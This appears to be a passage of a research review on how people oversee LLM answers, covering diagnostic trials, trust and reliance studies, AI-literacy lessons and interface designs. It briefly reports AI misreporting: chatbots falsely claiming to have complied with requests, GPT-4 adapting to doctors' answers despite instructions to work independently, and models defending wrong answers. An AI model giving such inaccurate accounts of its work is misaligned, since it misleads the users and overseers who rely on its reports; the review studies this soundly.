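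Another is that many doctors never saw GPT-4's best answer, so they couldn't have rejected it. Jonathan Chen, also an investigator, found that doctors were using the chatbot like a search engine, asking narrow questions, and that only a fraction realised they could paste in the whole case, as reported in The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024). The researchers, however, gave GPT-4 the full case with a prompt they had refined. If Chen is right, these doctors got too little from the chatbot because they thought of it as a search engine, the same belief that led Steven Schwartz to trust invented cases.

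Research with lay people shows how much the input can matter. *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases when researchers gave them the full description, but in fewer than 34.5 per cent when members of the public described the problem in conversation. The users didn't know what information the chatbot needed. This supports Chen's explanation only indirectly, because doctors know much more about which details matter, and in the trial they had the whole case in front of them.

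Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a redesigned workflow on 70 doctors, using the same cases and scoring. They customised GPT-4 to give its own assessment and comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. One group consulted it from the start, while the other answered first and consulted it afterwards.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
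|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87–90% |

The result for AI alone in the second trial is a range because the paper gives different figures in different places. The trial had no separate group working without AI, so the 75 per cent comes from the initial answers of the doctors who went first. Some of that group's gain may therefore come from reconsidering the case, which can help even without advice.

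The order of work seems to explain little of the improvement. The two groups' overall scores differed by 3 points, which could be due to chance. The group that saw the AI's answer first did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But both groups did much better than the doctors with GPT-4 in the earlier trial, so the changes they shared probably mattered more.

The written comparison of the two assessments doesn't look essential either, since it was optional for the group with the higher score. The assessments also weren't truly independent. When doctors answered first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answers. The AI was evidently copying or adapting to the doctors' answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first.

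Both groups saw a live demonstration of how to paste in the entire case, and both had a prompt that made GPT-4 produce a full assessment. This fits Chen's explanation. The doctors were also more experienced with AI, with 39 per cent using it at least weekly, compared with 16 per cent in the first trial. The prompt, the training and the doctors all differed between the trials, which Lin's summary leaves out: "The model did not change; the workflow did".

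The second trial also suggests that mistrust is not the whole explanation. Fourteen of the doctors who answered first read the AI's assessment and did not converse with it further, yet all of them changed something in their answers. In that group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors will evidently take advice when they see a complete answer, though these doctors were volunteers, and 91 per cent were already open to using AI for complex reasoning before the trial.

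Ordinary access to GPT-4 can help doctors without any redesign. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. That gain is within the first trial's interval of −4 to 8, so the two trials may disagree less than their main results suggest.

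Poor input is therefore a somewhat better supported explanation than mistrust, and order is the least supported. But no trial changed one of these factors while holding the others constant. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the explanations for the first trial's result as untested hypotheses. A direct test would give some doctors GPT-4's full answer, so they wouldn't have to write a prompt, and record which correct suggestions they rejected.

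### Low trust and rejected answers

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured that kind of rejection before testing ways to reduce it. Sixty lay people answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 decisions, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their own. After learning which answer was right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 64 or 71 per cent of the time, depending on the version.

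The researchers looked only at decisions where the person had initially disagreed with the AI. As trust rose, under-reliance fell (correlations between −0.90 and −0.74 across the three versions of the experiment) and over-reliance rose (0.50 to 0.78). These correlations are based on averages at each level of trust, which smooth out much of the variation between individual decisions, so trust predicts any one decision less well than they suggest.

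Trust also wasn't assigned at random. Someone who rated the AI poorly may have just watched it make several mistakes, or may have known the subject well enough to do without it. The researchers didn't ask participants how they thought the AI worked, so the results can't show whether a slogan like "just autocomplete" lowers trust.

Doctors rejected 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses that contradicted their own when their trust in it was low, and 40 per cent otherwise. They accepted 26 per cent of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower, so raising trust could let more errors through.

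## Whether teaching people how models work corrects the errors

A lesson that only lowers people's trust in an AI system may lead them to reject more of its good answers along with the bad ones. To improve oversight, teaching has to correct people's beliefs about how the system works, and the corrected beliefs have to help them judge which answers to accept. Most studies test only one of these steps.

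### Two tools for looking inside a model

Transformer Explainer is a free website that runs GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in the user's browser. Users type a sentence, follow it through the model's layers in an animated diagram, and see the probability of each possible next token. They can also change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, randomly assigned 90 people who knew little about generative AI to study the website, a blog post or a video, then gave them seven multiple-choice questions. The website group got 73.3 per cent right, significantly more than either other group. The video group scored about as low as the blog group but rated their understanding about as highly as the website group did. A clear explanation can therefore leave people thinking they learned more than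 they did.

Most of the questions were about the model's architecture, such as why it has several attention heads (the components that let it draw on earlier tokens). Someone can know this and still believe a chatbot that falsely writes "I checked the latest figures". A user can also learn to use the controls and still hold a folk theory of what they do. The designers wanted to show that temperature only changes probabilities, because people often think it controls creativity. One participant who praised the sliders described them as setting "how much creativity I want it to have", though this may have been shorthand.

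PatchLens, built by Lincroft and colleagues, shows what happens inside much larger models as they produce an answer. It displays a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the token closest to the model's internal state at that point. Users can also drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. In the standard example, they move a cell from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to the same sentence about the Colosseum, and the second answer changes from Rome to Paris. The state they moved must have influenced the answer, though the model may also hold the same information elsewhere.

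Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people without an AI background to one of the two tools, then gave them a 13-question test. The questions are closer to the beliefs that overseers act on. In one, a model writes, "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin." The correct answer is that the model generated the "99%" the same way as the rest of the sentence. Another is about what a model produces when a user asks why it gave an answer. The correct choice is newly generated text, and one wrong choice is a faithful trace of the model's internal steps.

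| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Share of answers correct | 57% | 67% |
| Self-rated ability to explain the topics (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |

Transformer Explainer led PatchLens by 1.22 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2.78-question lead for Transformer Explainer to a 0.34-question lead for PatchLens. The two tools may therefore have done equally well, or Transformer Explainer may be substantially better, but PatchLens is unlikely to be much better. A quarter of the gap comes from one question whose answer choices all mention the model's "weights", a word that the PatchLens lessons didn't teach. When the researchers put back six participants they had excluded, the gap shrank to 0.54 questions.

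Nobody took the test beforehand, and every participant used one of the tools, so the study can't show how much either tool taught. Guessing would produce an average of 3.25 correct answers, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known some answers already.

The two groups rated their own understanding almost equally despite the gap in scores. On a common scale, PatchLens users' ratings were 4.8 percentage points above their accuracy, while Transformer Explainer users' ratings were 10.5 points below theirs. Converting a five-point rating to a percentage is somewhat arbitrary, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than either number. People who rated themselves higher tended to score higher overall. It is less clear whether participants knew which topics they had understood, since 15 of them gave all nine topics the same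 rating.

The PatchLens group's three weakest topics included how a confident answer differs from a correct one and how generating an answer differs from retrieving it, both of which matter a great deal for oversight. The group's self-ratings also exceeded its scores the most on these topics. An overseer with these gaps would misjudge when to check a model's answers and be fairly confident in that judgment.

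A well-informed user of coding agents could lose a point on one of the test's questions. It asks what text the model takes as input in a long conversation, and the only answer marked correct is "all of the conversation so far". A summary is marked wrong, although that answer is closer to the truth once a product has compacted the conversation.

### Why language models may be hard to teach

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, gave 605 US adults an interactive article, a static version of it or no lesson at all. Each person was tested on one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or the assumptions built into datasets. After the interactive articles, scores fell on language models but rose on the other three topics. Scores on language models also fell in the other two conditions, although the fall among people who had no lesson could be due to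 chance. Readers of the interactive article on language models nevertheless raised their rating of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. A simpler explanation is that the questions before and after the lesson were about different scenarios. For language models, people first considered a system that summarised scientific papers, and later a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a court brief. If the second scenario was harder, scores would fall whatever people had read.

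Fairness scores rose from 0.47 to 0.77 with the interactive article, but they also rose from 0.39 to 0.75 with no lesson, so the article can't explain most of the gain. Across all four topics, final scores didn't differ significantly between the three conditions after adjustment for starting scores. The study is therefore equally weak evidence that the articles worked on three topics and that they failed on the fourth. Its questions on language models also concerned risks and sensible uses, such as whether a legal brief might contain outdated case law. The interactive article let readers hide a word in a sentence and watch a model's guesses change, which wouldn't obviously help them answer such questions.

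More convincing evidence of the difficulty comes from a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran with 13 philosophy graduate students before building PatchLens. Several students doubted that what they saw applied to their own questions, because the workshop's model only continued text and didn't behave like an assistant. Their doubt was reasonable. A person may learn that a model uses only its weights and the prompt, then go back to a product that inserts saved notes and search results into that prompt. To predict what the product will do, the person also needs facts about it that the lesson didn't include.

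Some of the workshop students also became less sure of their understanding. One with a computer science background reported, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work." The students whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start and were making competent observations, so the drop may have been progress. A fall in self-rated understanding therefore isn't a sign that a lesson failed.

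Vocabulary is another obstacle. In the comparison of the two tools, 45 per cent of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 9 per cent of PatchLens users. PatchLens users more often had trouble finding or using the controls (34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent). Lincroft and colleagues take these results as a sign that the subject may not be the barrier, but this interpretation is less persuasive because PatchLens users did not score higher.

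### A four-minute lesson and eight puzzles

The most direct test of whether knowing how models work changes people's acceptance of their answers is small. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text introduced ChatGPT and its uses. The other added that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, showed examples of its errors, and gave advice on prompts and checking. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. All the students then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

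| | Control text | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Correct decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Students who read the lesson reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They also rejected nearly twice as many of its right answers as the control group did, a statistically significant difference. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers, by 7 percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted was 14 points, compared with 25 in the control group, so they were, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

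Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall, and the published figures imply a confidence interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. These results fit general aversion quite well. The study would have needed about 250 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of 7 points.

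The decision they measured is also ambiguous, because a student who enjoys puzzles might turn down a solution without thinking it wrong. Across both groups, students turned down wrong solutions 69 times and then chose the right answer from four options only 22 times (32 per cent). Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so many of them evidently hadn't worked out what the mistake was.

The content of the lesson may explain why it didn't improve their judgement. A model generates true and false statements by the same process, so knowing about next-token prediction is a reason to doubt every answer equally. The lesson also explained that errors occur unpredictably, which is true but doesn't help anyone find them.

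Some of the lesson's advice was doubtful. It recommended asking ChatGPT for its reasoning because this makes it easier to understand how ChatGPT arrived at its answer, which encourages readers to treat the displayed reasoning as a record of how the answer was produced. It also suggested asking the same question several times and choosing the most suitable response, which could easily lead a student to take a repeated answer as a confirmed one.

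### Lessons that include something to look for

A warning might work better if it told people where the system is likely to fail. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which over-reliance fell after people read a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. They also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute lesson reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as a chatbot.

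General calls for scepticism look less promising. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from a German research centre, describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson that included practice. French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they also judged replies and rewrote prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The analysis compared 76 pupils from the workshop with 40 who hadn't attended.

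| | Without workshop | With workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

Unlike the Estonian students, these pupils mostly became less accepting of answers in the cases that warranted it. They also distinguished more sharply between the chatbot's answers to good prompts and its answers to incomplete ones, which looks like better judgment, but the evidence is mixed. On a standard measure of how well pupils told good prompts from incomplete ones, regardless of how readily they accepted either, the workshop group scored 0.53 and the others 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance.

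Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the workshop group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. To protect pupils' privacy, the researchers didn't collect their conversations, so they inferred the quality of the answers from the type of prompt. The workshop both explained how models work and gave pupils practice, so its effects can't be credited to either one alone. The practice seems the more likely cause, since pupils had rehearsed checking whether a prompt contained what the task required.

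Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a randomised trial with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and hadn't been to university (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*). A short animation or set of images made participants less willing to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems but no less willing to ask about lower-risk ones, which is the pattern a good lesson should produce. However, the trial measured what people intended to ask, and those who do ask still have to judge the answer.

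### AI literacy and overconfidence

Puppart and Aru cite research by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less over-reliance and under-reliance on it. Such knowledge usually takes far longer than four minutes to acquire, and people who seek it out may be more careful anyway.

People who know more about AI can also be more overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people overestimated how well they had done on tasks with ChatGPT, and the more AI-literate did so more than novices. Someone who expects to have done well has less reason to check, though overestimating one's own results isn't the same as accepting wrong answers.

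*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a survey study, found mixed results for AI literacy. Students who relied more heavily on LLMs tended to believe more strongly that LLMs made their writing more original, and this link was stronger among students with higher AI literacy. Students whose use was more dependent also tended to be more confident in their own ability, but this link was weaker among those with higher AI literacy. Both differences were small, each explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in students' answers.

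Part of the problem is that many studies measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a model's training rated themselves higher than a control group did on understanding AI, and even on programming it, but not detectably higher on recognising AI persuasion. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' self-ratings predicted neither how they handled the chatbot nor how well they did on the problems. An employer who judges a training course by how much it raises staff confidence could therefore approve one that teaches very little.

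The effect of even a good lesson may fade, and Puppart and Aru tested students right after they read the text, while Clerc and colleagues waited only two days. Lincroft and colleagues point out that learners return to a chat window that displays none of what they were shown, which is a reason to consider changing the window as well as teaching its users.

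## Whether interface design corrects the errors

An interface can influence oversight through a label or notice that corrects the overseer's estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong, a link that makes the answer easier to check, or a forced pause that makes people think before they accept it. Only the first depends on correcting a mistaken belief, so a design can improve oversight without correcting any of users' mistaken beliefs about the AI. Even when a design does correct a belief, people may go on accepting the same answers.

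### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources let users check the assumption that an answer came from somewhere reliable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people, from novices to experts on LLMs, thought aloud as they each answered three questions with ChatGPT. Their final answer agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

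The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself, which is weak evidence that it was right. Across both rounds, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One participant noticed that ChatGPT's calculation was wrong because it had used the wrong size for a Go board.

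The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, chosen because most people get them wrong unaided. For each question, participants saw a fixed reply from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. A reply could include an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not run their own searches.

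| What the reply included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between those two effects was statistically significant. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, presumably because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. When they also saw sources, they accepted slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Sources therefore helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and sources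 made them more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants accepted its answer 63 per cent of the time if they opened a link and 76 per cent of the time if they did not. They chose whether to click, so part of that difference may reflect how careful they already were. The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all were real and relevant and that they mostly provided accurate information, whereas some people in the think-aloud study had come across broken or irrelevant links.

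ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers, and a different product, Perplexity, supplied the links. The links therefore didn't show where the answers came from, but they still helped people judge the answers.

Citations can also raise trust without anyone reading them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. The researchers found these by searching for pages relevant to the finished answer. For some participants, they replaced them with links from other people's questions. Answers with citations earned more trust, and five citations earned no more than one. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, but the researchers report that even these raised trust compared with none.

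In Ding and colleagues' study, participants hovered over a citation to see its address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. A random citation therefore seems to raise trust mainly when nobody checks it. People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. The researchers measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers, so their results don't conflict with the gain in discrimination in the Theta experiment.

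In that experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 83.3 per cent with a consistent one and about 73 per cent with none, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. The contradictory explanations covered only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

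Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions, but they didn't test this. Highlighting them would help only where contradictions are a sign of error, and in the later experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues they weren't.

### Evidence for each claim

A citation at the end of a paragraph can suggest that the source supports the whole paragraph. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface designed to correct this impression. It splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches the answer's claims with evidence. It then marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer left out.

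Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers each used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary citation interface for another. In both tasks, they edited a draft of about 300 words that an LLM had written about papers on Mars exploration.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unedited) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
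| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants' trust in the LLM fell by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44), but the amount of its text they kept didn't change detectably.

This doesn't show that they let through more errors, or the same number. The reliance measure counts changed words, so a participant who checks every claim and finds it sound scores the same as one who checks nothing, and correcting a wrong figure may change only one word. The reliance score also came from the separate draft, while PaperTrail marked up the chatbot's answers to participants' questions. To test whether the display helps people tell errors from sound claims, the study would have needed a draft with known errors and a count of how many each participant corrected.

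Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface took effort that users would otherwise have spent on editing. The lower usability rating and earlier research on explanations are consistent with this. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. Users may ignore detailed evidence if there is too much to read, even if it would make each check more reliable.

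### Showing how the system searched

Users often can't tell whether a chatbot searched the web for a given answer. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 regular users four versions of a search chatbot. The first showed only the answer. The second added sources, and the third also showed the search query the system had composed from the conversation. The fourth added a line stating whether the response was in the source documents.

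Most participants could roughly describe a model trained on a lot of text, but their descriptions were too abstract to help them explain a particular result. One participant described the system as calculating the next word, and then as finding resources "in this database". Yet participants rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and nearly half of those who gave their background worked in or studied computer science.

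Participants noticed the sources and often opened them, but most couldn't tell from the links that the system had searched the web. Some had seen invented links before, or used products that found links only after writing the answer, so their uncertainty was reasonable. Three participants who already knew more about such systems understood that the system had searched, and two others worked it out from seeing the links together with the query.

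The researchers displayed the query to show users that the system used earlier parts of the conversation. Nobody seems to have learned this from the display, but people used the query to repeat the search in an ordinary search engine, which made independent checking easier.

Satisfaction fell as the interfaces revealed more. But Degachi and colleagues always showed the interfaces in the same order, so tiredness or an earlier bad answer could have caused the drop. One participant reported checking less carefully near the end, while others became more critical. The study didn't measure how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

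### Adapting to the user's trust

A display that makes a trusting user more careful may push a distrustful one into rejecting good answers. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore varied what the AI displayed according to the user's latest trust rating. When trust was below 5 out of 10, the AI added an explanation in favour of its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. Users in between saw neither. This approach is meant to offset the effects of trust but does not address users' beliefs about how the system works.

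In experiments with a simulated AI, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent when users' trust was low, and counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent when it was high. Showing the same kind of text regardless of trust worked less well, and doctors who always saw a supporting explanation made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who never saw one. The two-sided display that Palod and colleagues tested lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers, possibly because everyone in its group saw it for every answer.

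The researchers then tested the idea with a real LLM (a small Llama model from Meta) and 60 lay people answering school science questions. The figures cover decisions where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

| | Same display for everyone | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
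| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across the low-trust and high-trust decisions together, the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell from 83.5 to 68.2 per cent. Someone who follows advice at random scores 100 per cent on average, however often they follow it, so blanket caution can't produce such a fall. People got better at telling right advice from wrong, which most other designs have not achieved.

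The comparison has two possible confounds. The adapted display could change later trust, and therefore which decisions counted as low-trust or high-trust. In the first experiment, people who saw an explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the pause may have contributed to the result.

A real product would face a larger problem because it has no direct measure of how much its user trusts it. Participants in the study rated their trust after every question, just after they learned the right answer. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the ratings and were poor at identifying moments of very low or high trust. A product could include a trust questionnaire, but few people would put up with one after every reply.

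### Forcing a pause or a first guess

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Examples include withholding the AI's answer until the user has committed to their own, and making the user wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published the best-known test in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions.

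However, the same summary includes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who arguably need them most.

Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause reduced over-reliance when they imposed it only at moments of high trust. At moments of low trust, they told users the AI was "thinking", although it was doing no extra reasoning. This message didn't reduce inappropriate reliance, and if it had, it would have done so by giving users a false belief about the system.

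Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice. Nearly 400 US adults answered two hard questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and then answered again. A control group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw one of these versions:

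- **A reminder.** Every piece of advice ended with a request to verify it.
- **Highlighting.** Words to which the model had assigned a low probability appeared in pink or red.
- **An implied answer.** The advice included the argument or the steps of the calculation but left the reader to work out the conclusion.

On the law school questions, highlighting and the implied answer both reduced over-reliance. People in these groups also tended to follow less of the good advice, though that drop could be due to chance. People took considerably longer when using the implied answer. None of the three versions detectably improved the accuracy of final answers on either task.

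Only the reminder improved the researchers' overall measure of appropriate reliance, and it did so on the law school questions but not with the jars. The measure divides the share of good advice people follow by the share of bad advice they follow, so it can rise even when greater caution leads to fewer correct decisions. For example, if someone goes from following 80 per cent of good advice and 40 per cent of bad to following 40 and 10 per cent, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. If half of the advice is bad, though, their correct decisions fall from 70 to 65 per cent. The reminder's improvement doesn't have this problem, because people followed more of the good advice as well as less of the bad, but it rests on just two questions.

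The highlighting could also lead users to believe that red text always marks a doubtful fact. A word can have a low probability because the model had several equally good ways to phrase the sentence. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that users need to know this to interpret the colours, but participants learned only that red meant "uncertain".

Guessing first wasn't enough to make people in the experiment choose reliably between their own answer and the advice. Their accuracy on the law school questions rose from 36.0 per cent before the advice to 46.1 per cent after it, but would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had always chosen the right answer when either their first guess or the advice was right. The experiment can't show whether guessing first helps, because everyone did it, including the control group. In the redesigned diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who committed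 to an answer before seeing the AI's did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

### Memory displays and controls

A page listing what a chatbot has saved could correct two of the beliefs people expressed in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Someone who thinks everything disappears with the chat would see that it doesn't, and someone unsure whether a memory function exists would find one. The page would be less useful to people who think memory is part of the training data, because a list of notes doesn't show how the product uses them.

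The existing controls all require users to already know something about memory. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, point out that deleting a note requires first discovering that it exists, and that a temporary chat protects only people who choose it before they start typing. Switching memory off also loses the notes a user wants. The paper cites research in which people misunderstood what deleting their data accomplishes, and a study in which users rated a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see the memory. The higher ratings don't show that users understood the memory.

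Xu and colleagues designed an alternative called FENCE. They first collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI to forget something they had told it, and sorted the information into 15 categories. A FENCE user selects categories once, and the software then keeps any conversation that touches on one of them out of memory. The model can still use the information in the current chat, and the user can override the rule in a particular case.

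Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of reviewing memories afterwards. With FENCE, they reported a substantially clearer understanding of what the system would remember and why, and they described it as more usable and trustworthy. This is evidence about belief, but it consists of people's ratings of their own understanding, which can be high even when they have learned little, as happened with the video in the Transformer Explainer study.

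FENCE also addresses the needs of users who want the system to forget something, whereas many overseers need it to remember an instruction, such as never to email clients without approval. A better test for overseers would show people a memory page, ask whether an instruction given on Monday will apply in a new chat on Friday, and compare their predictions with what the product does.

Editable summaries and links to retrieved memories need the same test, because they could replace one false belief with another. A user who mistakes ChatGPT's incomplete summary or source list for a full record may stop worrying about what it leaves out.

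### Notices about what the product can do

Chatbots are a poor source of information about their own abilities. In the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, chatbots falsely claimed to have complied with requests. A notice outside the conversation, such as "Web search is off", avoids this problem because ordinary software can generate it from the product's settings. The software can also update the notice when the product changes, whereas users may still rely on what they learned in 2023.

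The evidence for such notices is mostly indirect. Users in those conversations seemed to learn from limits they could see, such as the chatbot's refusals to produce pictures. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data, which reduced over-reliance, was also specific about where a system was likely to fail.

The reminder that Bo and colleagues tested is weaker support, because it asked people to verify the advice without describing what the model could or couldn't do. They also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on wrong guidance from an LLM. Both results were short-term, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every reply. People should be less likely to ignore a notice that appears only when it matters, such as when someone pastes a link into a chatbot that can't open it.

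Where a notice appears probably matters too. Degachi and colleagues cite a study in which students formed their beliefs about web search engines more from the systems' cues and feedback than from explicit instruction. This suggests that a notice beside the text box would work better than a help page. To test such a notice, researchers could give two groups the same chatbot and replies, show the notice to only one group, and measure both what people think the chatbot can do and which replies they accept.

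### How often people question replies in real conversations

All of these designs depend on users acting on them. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of the cases where they could have, and that this scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a scrutiny rate of about 71 per cent or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help reached that level more often (14.0 per cent) than those that began with a writing task (5.2 per cent). One possible reason is that users can tell an answer is bad when a program fails to run, but may get no such sign from a bad paragraph.

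Users often had little to inspect. About 31.9 per cent of replies invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 per cent included a web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. Correcting for errors in the software that detected appeals to authority lowers the ratio to roughly 16 to 1. The true gap is probably smaller, because the saved records may also have lost links that users saw on screen.

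Users scrutinised replies somewhat more when the replies suggested verifying the information. The ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 23 per cent higher after such replies, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 24 per cent higher. Expressions of uncertainty were more weakly associated with both ratios. Biswas and Lin didn't assign these features at random, and a chatbot may suggest verification mainly on subjects where people would be careful anyway.

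In these records, users who request support, for example by asking "Are you sure?", are asking the chatbot itself, and the model that produced a wrong answer may simply defend it. The researchers didn't check whether the replies were right, so the 28.7 per cent can't show whether users questioned the wrong ones.
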